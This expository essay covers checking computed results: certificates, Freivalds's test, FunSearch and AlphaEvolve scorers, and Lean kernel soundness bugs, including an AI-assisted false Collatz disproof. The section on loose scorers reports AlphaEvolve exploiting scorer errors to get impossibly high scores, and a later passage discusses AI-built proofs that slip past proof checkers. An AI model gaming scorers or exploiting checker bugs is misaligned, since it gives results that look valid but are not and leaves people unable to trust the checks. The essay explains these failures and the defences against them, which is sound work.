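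A *certificate* is extra information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. For example, the number 17 is a certificate for the answer "1649 is not prime". Computer scientists use this idea to classify yes-or-no questions. Roughly, as Recht (2026) explains in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, the class P contains the questions that a computer can answer efficiently, and the class NP contains those where every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check efficiently. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody has settled whether everything in NP is also in P, which is known as the P versus NP problem.

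The definition of NP requires an easy check only for the answer "yes". For example, a school timetable without clashes proves that such a timetable exists. If none exists, there may be no short way to prove it, and a month of failed searching is only weak evidence. Recht uses the name coNP for the class of questions whose "no" answers are easy to check.

Factoring belongs to both classes when posed as the question of whether *N* has a prime factor below some number *k*. Such a factor certifies a yes, and the complete list of prime factors certifies a no, because a checker can confirm that they are all prime, that none is below *k*, and that they multiply to *N*. Recht writes that questions with easy checks for both yes and no answers tend to be easy to answer, and can name only three that still lack efficient algorithms, one of which is factoring. So the huge gap between finding factors and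 checking them reflects the methods people know, and no theorem guarantees that it will last. A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA, but the check would still be just as reliable.

A certificate can also settle a dispute without revealing the method. In November 2026, rumours spread that AI laboratories had found a way to break RSA. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published method and no demonstration on a real-size key. A laboratory that could factor such keys could prove it by posting the factors of RSA-2048, the largest number on the challenge list.

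### Proving that a number is prime

A factor proves that a number is composite, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is prime. Some tests can show that a number is composite without finding a factor, but passing them doesn't prove that it is prime either. One such test uses the fact that if *n* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *n*, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. For *n* = 91, 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64, so 91 is composite. But 3⁹⁰ leaves remainder 1, so trying only *a* = 3 would not show that 91, which is 7 × 13, is composite.

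In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime *n* has a short certificate that it is prime, consisting of a number *g* and the prime factors of *n* − 1. The checker confirms that *g*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*, and that *g* raised to the power (*n* − 1)/*q* does not, for each prime *q* that divides *n* − 1. The powers of *g* therefore leave *n* − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with *n*. These remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to *n* − 1, so *n* is prime.

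For 17, the only prime that divides 16 is 2, and *g* = 3 works because 3¹⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17, while 3⁸ leaves remainder 16. With larger numbers, each *q* needs its own certificate, and so on down to 2, but the certificates together stay short. Producing them can be hard because it requires factoring *n* − 1.

In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena introduced an efficient algorithm that decides whether a number is prime. It needs no certificate, but a person who runs it has to trust that the program has no bugs.

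### Checking an output without trusting the program

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it on inputs with known answers, but these tests don't show whether its next answer is right. In 1989 the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking that one answer instead. Their checker may run the program again on other inputs, but it doesn't depend on how the program works. It accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and very probably rejects the answer if it is wrong.

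One of their examples concerns networks of dots and lines. Suppose a program reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to see whether the shuffled copy matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program gets this right every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer will fit the secret choice only half the time. After a few dozen rounds, a wrong report is very unlikely to go undetected. This checks a "no" answer for which nobody knows a short certificate.

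Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer argued in 2011 for building the check into the program's output. A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a certificate that a much simpler program can verify. For the greatest common divisor in the factoring example, an ordinary program given 1683 and 1649 returns 17. A certifying one also returns 49 and −48, which satisfy 49 × 1649 − 48 × 1683 = 17. Two divisions show that 17 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any other common divisor must also divide 17, so none can be larger. The user doesn't have to read the program that found these numbers, but does have to understand why they prove the answer.

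In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found an especially fast way to check the multiplication of matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). Suppose a program receives two matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C* as their product. Repeating the multiplication would take as much work as doing it the first time. Freivalds's test instead uses a list *r* of random zeros and ones, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Each step multiplies a matrix by a single column, which takes far less work than multiplying two matrices.

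Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). If the program returns 13 in place of 12, the four possible choices of *r* give these results:

| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | error found |
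| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | error found |

A wrong product of any size passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If an entry in column *j* of *C* is wrong, the possible lists *r* form pairs that differ only in position *j*. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* in the wrong entry's row, so the gap can be zero for at most one list in each pair. Twenty independent rounds reduce the probability to at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. A correct product always passes. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds take less than a hundredth of the work of the usual multiplication.

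This bound holds for every possible wrong answer, provided the program returns *C* before anyone picks *r*, because the randomness in Freivalds's test comes from the checker. The false-acceptance rate of casting out nines, by contrast, depends on who makes the mistakes. The same kind of randomness also allows proofs that a reader can check at a few random spots.

### Method, cost and longer keys

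Multiplying the factors cannot confirm the other claims in the September 2026 announcements, such as that Devin or Claude did the work described, that factoring RSA-260 cost about $414,000, or that Lu's sieving was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known before it. To check those claims, an outsider would need the code and logs or would have to repeat part of the run.

The factors of one number also don't show how hard the next one will be to factor. RSA users care most about this difficulty, because their keys should have at least 2048 bits, as UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* noted when RSA-250 was factored. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 1024-bit number needs about 30 times the work of RSA-896. That would be roughly 900 GPU-years, or about five months on 2,048 GPUs, which supports Weis's warning that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations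 with large GPU fleets. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2048-bit number needs 35 billion times the work of RSA-896, which implies about a trillion GPU-years. *New RSA number factored* estimates about ten billion times the effort of RSA-260, which is several times less work but still far out of reach.

Both figures are extrapolated from the running time of known algorithms. They leave out practical obstacles such as memory, and they would be far too high if someone found a better method. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. Experts have to study the method to assess the saving. Even if someone used it to factor a 1024-bit key, multiplying the factors would confirm only that the attack had worked, not that it was cheaper.

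## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, where a scorer selects programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) work on problems where a checker can give partial credit, unlike checking a factorization by multiplication, where a near miss counts for nothing. People write an automatic scorer for each problem. A language model writes programs, and their scores determine which ones the system keeps.

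### Building a cap set

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A *cap set* is a set of points with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points form a line. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their coordinates are either all the same or all different. For *n* = 2, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, but adding (2,2) would create a line with (0,0) and (1,1). The problem is to find the largest cap set for each *n*, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6.

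Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, asked the model for a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than for a list of points. A fixed piece of code, the skeleton, then goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. Even a bad function therefore produces a valid cap set, though probably a small one, so the scorer nearly always has something to rank.

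The starting function gave every point the same priority. If the skeleton takes tied points in counting order, in eight dimensions it selects the 256 points with no coordinate equal to 2, compared with the record at the time of 496 points.

### One round of the loop

FunSearch stores its programs and their scores in separate groups called islands. In each round it picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring those that are short and score well. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and adds the opening line of a version 2. Codey, a language model for coding, writes the rest of version 2.

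The scorer runs the new program, confirms that the output is a cap set, and counts its points. The system discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or produce invalid output, and stores the others with their scores. Periodically, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving half. The published results took on the order of a million programs, typically with 15 copies of the model writing programs and 150 processors scoring them.

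The model, the scorer and the store carry out Campbell's three mechanisms of variation, selection and preservation. The islands also help with the conflict he noticed between variation and preservation, because a store that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill up with near-copies of one program.

But the variation isn't blind in Campbell's sense, because the prompt lists earlier programs in order of score and the model can continue the kinds of changes that have raised scores. The selection also differs from natural selection, because a person chose the goal, wrote the scorer and can rewrite it when the results disappoint.

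The comparison with evolution is least helpful on justification. A complete check permanently establishes that a set is a cap set, whereas survival shows only that an animal suits the conditions it has met so far, and it may die when the climate changes.

### Checking 512 points

In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch matched the best known cap set sizes, which range from 9 to 236 points. In dimension eight, it found a cap set of 512 points.

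Any two points determine the third point on their line. In each position, the third coordinate is whatever brings the sum to a multiple of 3. For each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs in the set, the checker works out the third point and checks whether it is in the set. For example, the set contains the point made of eight 1s and the point made of eight 2s. The third point on their line is eight 0s, which is not in the set, so this pair passes. If every pair passes, the set contains no line. The check takes about a million small additions, which a laptop can finish in a moment.

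Anyone who has the list can do this without a language model or the program that FunSearch found. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the program compares coordinates counted from the front with coordinates counted from the back, and they used this to describe the set by hand as four groups of 128 points.

The check proves that the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points, but it doesn't show whether 513 is possible. The 512 points are a certificate, in the sense used for the class NP, that a cap set of that size exists. Nobody knows a short certificate that no larger set exists, and trying every possibility is infeasible because there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ of them.

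As *n* grows, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like *C*ⁿ for some number *C*. FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, but the upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756. The new bound came from an *admissible set*, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. A computer can check the recipe, but deriving the bound on *C* from it requires an older theorem. The search also needed help from the researchers, who noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and restricted the search to symmetric sets. This let FunSearch find much larger admissible sets.

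### AlphaEvolve's results

FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, and it needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch needed millions. For mathematical problems it usually evolves programs that are themselves search procedures. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to the model can lead to millions of fast trials. A procedure that made big gains at the start may be useless later, when only fine adjustments are left. Different programs can therefore score well at different stages, even though the constructions are judged by the same standard throughout.

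Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, needs 49.

A larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved and some open. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It packed 11 unit cubes into a cube of side 2.895, down from the previous record of 2.912. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The maximum is unknown but is at most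 868.

The study also reports AlphaEvolve's failures. One problem was to find a long list of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every second term, every third term and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest such list has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 without help and 380 after the researchers suggested a useful pattern. It also searched for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none, which is weak evidence that the conjectures are true.

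Some of the records were later beaten. AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound in a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers from 1.1446 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. So the "best known result" that a system beats can be one that few people had worked on. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at problems where the right combination of standard ideas exists but nobody has had the time to look for it.

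The search works best when the scorer gives credit for getting closer to a solution. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. The team scored each arrangement by the gaps between cylinders, because most small adjustments would leave the number of touching pairs unchanged. Within two hours, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with an error of around 10⁻²³. With eight cylinders, the error got stuck at 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible but doesn't prove it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a partial proof.

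### Claims that go beyond the scored cases

A scorer can check a finished cap set completely, but the researchers sometimes wanted a rule that works for infinitely many cases, and a scorer can try only some of those. In one experiment AlphaEvolve built sets of numbers that seemed to beat a standard estimate for primes near a billion. The scores were right, but the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear for larger primes.

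For another problem of this kind, AlphaEvolve found a rule for building small sets that contain a line in every direction, and the rule worked for many primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof of a formula for the sizes of the sets. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean for three dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof was too hard for it, so mathematicians had to check that one by hand.

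The same difficulty arises when people want the program itself. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, scoring candidates on a simulator fed with past workloads. A good score is a reason to expect good performance in future only if future workloads resemble past ones, and Popper rejected that inductive step. Google tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured it in service, where it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. These tests give good evidence that the rule works, though of a weaker kind than the 130,816 lookups.

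### The method in late 2026

By late 2026 this kind of search had become an ordinary tool. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes it as a product for customers whose code already works but needs to perform better. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. The problem collection from the 67-problem study is also still in use. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, cites a version from July 2026.

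FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are no longer the most independent AI systems for mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) places them before newer systems such as DeepMind's Aletheia, which produced several papers with minimal human intervention. With AlphaEvolve, someone still has to specify exactly what counts as a good answer. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Both may be typical, because writing a first scorer is quick but finding out that it rewards the wrong thing can take much longer.

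### Taking out the model, or the evolution

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports experiments on how much the language model contributes to FunSearch. The team removed or replaced one part of the system at a time and ran each version five times on the task of finding a particular admissible set with 3,003 members.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
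|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the model always gets the starting prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| A different language model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With five runs each, the difference between two successes and one could easily be luck. The average sizes are more informative, and they show that removing the skeleton or the evolution especially hurt the results.

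The random edits inserted, deleted and changed operations in the code. The team tuned them by hand while looking at good programs, and kept having to add operations that they had missed. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 members short of the full set of 3,003, which the complete system found after about two million programs. So the model matters a great deal, but the best run with random edits still found about 92% of the set, which the team had not expected. Much of that result came from the rest of the system, including a skeleton that people wrote. StarCoder also missed the complete set, but its sets were large enough to beat the earlier record for the bound on *C*.

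Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model in FunSearch makes little use of the problem's context. They see it as a source of varied, runnable programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. This fits their finding that the choice of model made little difference as long as it was trained on enough code.

The model's knowledge matters more in AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues found that results on matrix multiplication got worse when they removed the evolution, removed the background information from the prompt, or used only a small model. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one on an easy problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published record but still cost less, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in some calls to a cheaper model sometimes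 worked better than using the best model alone, possibly because the cheaper model's suggestions, though worse, were different.

Hints from people also mattered. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve kept producing constructions well short of the best known size. When the researchers told it that a better size was possible, without saying how to reach it, its constructions improved at once.

All these changes affect how often the search succeeds, and success can be rare. Only 4 of 140 runs of the full FunSearch reached 512 points in eight dimensions. At a million programs a run, that would be one success for every 35 million programs. This rarity doesn't weaken the result, because the check on the 512 points is sound.

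### When the scorer is loose

Cap sets involve only whole numbers, which computers handle exactly. Many of AlphaEvolve's other problems involve curves, areas and distances. For these, a scorer usually rounds numbers and samples a curve at a limited number of points.

Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, but the scorer tests it only at whole numbers. The function *x*² − *x* passes because its values there are 0, 0, 2, 6 and so on, even though it equals −1/4 at *x* = 1/2. Few functions written without the scorer in mind would fail only between the test points. But if going below zero improves the score, a search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to find a function that does so between those points. A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes can therefore be far too low for the results of such a search.

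Georgiev and colleagues saw this often enough to call it a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated an integral numerically. The search always ended with irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimate and got impossibly high scores. On related problems, the team allowed only step functions with fixed step widths, whose integrals are plain sums, and AlphaEvolve improved the published bounds.

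In another case the scorer's geometry was wrong. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can have for a given number of links, and the answers form a curve. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two of its points can pass below it. The search placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it reported a smaller area than the proven minimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with lines that can never pass below the curve, and the search then converged to the right answer.

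They noticed this because the minimum had already been proved. On an open problem, a small gain from rounding errors would look just like a modest record.

Exact arithmetic removes the rounding problem. A method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices can be written as a table of numbers, and it is correct if those numbers satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. A search that adjusts the numbers gradually ends with values like 0.4999998, which satisfy the equations only approximately. Novikov and colleagues had the scorer round every entry to the nearest whole or half number before testing, so any method that passed was exactly correct. For a problem about the signs of functions, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer that rounds with a slower one that uses exact fractions. In the cylinder problem, pairs of nearly parallel cylinders created a loophole, which they closed by requiring all contacts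 to lie within a box 100 units wide.

When a strict scorer is too slow to run on every candidate, a search can often use a fast one and apply the strict check only to the winner. For the 593 spheres, the search stopped with tiny overlaps, and a short mathematical argument then showed that an arrangement with no overlaps exists close by. The team hasn't done this for every record. Georgiev and colleagues also searched for sets of points spread so evenly over a sphere that they give the exact average of certain functions. They accepted sets with an error below 10⁻⁸ and left it to future work to prove that exact solutions exist nearby.

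## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that a proof checker accepted

A proof assistant, a program that verifies a proof down to the basic rules of logic, is the strictest check mathematicians have. In July 2026 the most popular one, Lean, accepted an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. A second program that people use to catch such mistakes also accepted it.

### How Lean checks a proof

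The user of a proof assistant writes both the statement and the proof in a precise language, and the program checks every step. Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, now has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", an author can write a function that takes a proof of "A and B" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. If the author forgets to swap them, the function returns an object of type "A and B" instead of "B and A", and Lean rejects the proof. So a program can check a proof by checking types, which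 requires no understanding of why the proof works.

People rarely write such functions in full. They give Lean short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation, or have an AI model write the commands. Lean's elaborator then fills in the details and produces the complete function, called a proof term. Bugs in the tactics or wrong guesses by the model shouldn't matter, because Lean's small kernel checks the finished term. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the term to a certificate in cryptography.

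According to Lean's manual, acceptance means that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Anyone who adds a false axiom can prove whatever they like from it, so a reader still has to check the axioms and definitions. But nobody has to read the proof itself, which is often too long for anyone to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Confidence in a proof like that depends almost entirely on the kernel being correct.

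### One proof and two bugs

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

De Moura (2026) recounts the history of the false disproof in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with the help of AI and published it on 25 July. It had no gaps marked to be filled in later, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from False, so the same bug could just as easily have "proved" that the Collatz conjecture is true. An accepted proof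 of False is also conclusive evidence that the checker is unsound. De Moura's team pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

For one complicated kind of type definition, the kernel builds a helper version of the type, and the bug meant that it could drop an argument in the process before checking it. The elaborator does check that argument, so writing Lean in the usual way would not have triggered the bug. Kumar's proof bypassed the elaborator and sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested closing off that route, but de Moura called this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly. Lean's design assumes that nobody needs to trust anything outside the kernel.

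Nanoda did check the argument that the kernel skipped, but it failed to check another kind of expression properly. The Lean (2026) release note of 28 July explains how one proof could exploit both bugs. Because the kernel never checked the argument, the proof could put anything there, including an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were found at the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

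After July, Lean's users had a reason to suspect a fault, which Tyler Burge's argument for trusting computer proofs by default treats as an exception.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each accept one in every 1,000 invalid proofs. If their errors are independent, both accept the same invalid proof one time in a million. If the generator is right once in 100 tries and the checkers accept every correct proof, a proof that passes one checker has a 0.91 probability of being correct, and a proof that passes both has a 0.9999 probability.

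The gain shrinks quickly if the errors are correlated. If the second checker accepts one in ten of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, the joint rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the errors were independent. If both checkers have the same bugs, the second catches none of the invalid proofs that the first misses.

Related errors are a concern for Lean because some of its checkers share a design. One of them, lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro (2024) explains that his code closely mirrors the official kernel, so proving his code correct would also be strong evidence that the official kernel is correct.

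 The price is that most bugs in one are also in the other, and lean4lean did have the July bug.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, offers some evidence on how often checkers make the same error. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97. Nine other checkers accepted at least one, and six of those nine accepted the same one. If the nine had made their errors at random, the chance of six accepting the same proof would be below one in 100,000. Some of the six are obviously related, such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran. Others may have failed together because that test is harder than the rest, which is enough to make errors coincide even when programmers never see each other's code.

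A generator that searches for errors is a bigger problem. If both checkers accept the same invalid proof one time in a million, even a generator that submits invalid proofs at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one past both in a million attempts. A generator that can read the checkers' code can look for a bug in each and build a proof that uses both bugs, as Kumar's did. The rate at which the checkers accept ordinary bad proofs is then irrelevant.

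Against such a generator, a second checker helps because the generator then needs a usable bug in both checkers at the same time. If each checker independently had a usable bug in one week out of ten, both would have one in about one week out of a hundred. This tenfold improvement is worthwhile but far short of a factor of 1,000, and people who run old versions don't get it.

### Paulson's spare car

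Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the fix. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proof terms for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

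Paulson prefers a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. In Milner's systems, a theorem is a protected kind of data. Programs can create theorems only by calling the functions for the basic rules of logic, in any order, so the systems don't need to store proofs. Paulson also wants a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated type definitions, including the rules behind the July bug. In Isabelle, people construct such definitions from a few simple principles, so a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction. He admits that this is tedious and that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

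In a postmortem published two days later, de Moura drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He also considers proof terms one of the design's main advantages, since the kernel can check a finished term in a separate process from the code that produced it.

The case for a smaller kernel seems strong. Carneiro had already noted that no one had reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, and that bugs appeared when Lean 4's kernel gained new features, including the type definitions involved in the July incident. But a system can have a smaller kernel and still keep proof terms, which people who distrust an AI-written proof need if they want to check it with a second checker.

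### AI systems search for more bugs

Over the next three weeks, AI-assisted searches tested Paulson's doubt. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the bugs from the first round. The Lean (2026) release notes of 21 August describe further faults, one of which was also in nanoda.

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
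|---|---|---|
| An argument escaped checking (July) | Not affected, but the old version had another bug | Affected |
| Wrong result when testing whether something is a proposition | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Answers that depended on the order of earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Memory corruption on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Not affected | Not reported |

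The independence calculation leaves out faults like the second one, where a single false proof got past both programs without needing an unrelated bug in each. Yet lean4lean seems to have been unaffected, even though it is the close copy. So it is hard to predict from a checker's history which errors it will share.

These results weaken Paulson's comparison, since the spare car worked most of the time. His literal claim may still hold. In the cases that nanoda caught, AI systems and people found the bugs by looking for them, and nanoda then rejected the false proofs. It did not reveal any of these kernel bugs by rejecting a proof that someone believed.

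Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, in Lean's other checkers and in other proof assistants. Rocq, an older, related proof assistant, had a history of such bugs before people used AI to look for them. Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug, found during an AI-assisted code review, that made Lean display its usual check marks next to a tiny bogus proof of the theorem.

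All these searches were deliberate. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, which is reassuring but is only one expert's observation. AlphaEvolve exploited loose scorers without anyone asking it to, but Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so a search cannot approach a bug gradually by improving its score. A model could still find a bug by reading the kernel's source code and reasoning about it, as people do.

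Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, takes a position between two extreme reactions. Some people conclude that any result with Lean code is definitely correct, and others that a Lean check means little because the kernel had a bug and AI systems will exploit such bugs. According to the post, the July bug hardly matters when a generator makes honest mistakes, since nobody triggers it by accident, but it makes sense to use several up-to-date checkers when the generator may be trying to get an invalid proof accepted.

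### A checker with its own proof of correctness

Adding checkers makes a false acceptance less likely, but Breitner wanted a checker that was proven never to accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, and this work had already exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel. But his proof did not yet cover the type definitions behind the July bug. De Moura thinks that finishing that part of the proof would have revealed the bug.

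On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to build a less ambitious checker that, like a certifying algorithm, would justify each step it took, using a simpler logical system based on set theory. It would show that a particular accepted proof was valid, but not that the checker would always be right. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and Breitner abandoned it. One by-product survived, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated type definitions from a handful of basic ones and proves that they behave as they should. This is close to the tedious work Paulson had recommended.

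Breitner's next checker, con-leche, succeeded, and AI wrote most of it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, credits Claude with both the program and the proof of its correctness, under Breitner's heavy supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Claude.

The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type is a set and each object of that type is a member of the set. False is the empty set, and a proof of False would have to be a member of it, so con-leche cannot accept one. The argument assumes that the set theory is free of contradictions. Carneiro points out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove its own soundness outright.

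The official kernel is used to check a proof about its replacement, con-leche. This apparent circularity would cause harm only if con-leche were faulty and its correctness proof exploited a bug in the official kernel that hid the fault. The known bugs took deliberate effort to exploit, and anyone can run the same proof through other checkers.

A correct program can still go wrong if its compiler or the software it runs on has a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Running both programs would do little to catch an error in that algorithm, but con-leche's proof covers it. No such proof covers the compilers and runtimes, but the two programs use different ones, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug there.

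Running a second checker on a library of ordinary size takes little computation. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October, Lean's users have been able to recheck their work with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron using a single command, and in November mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But some projects are much larger than Mathlib's 2.5 million lines, and their proofs are both the hardest for people to read and the hardest to recheck. One has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size.

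## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, accepted before it was understood

Four months after Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians relied on Lean and several other checkers to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within a day, experts were confident that the hypothesis was true, although nobody, including the proof's author, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

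### What the hypothesis states

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *n* for every *n* from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this kind of estimate for the primes up to *x* is below √*x* ln *x* / (8π) for all but small *x*. When *x* is a million, that limit is about 550.

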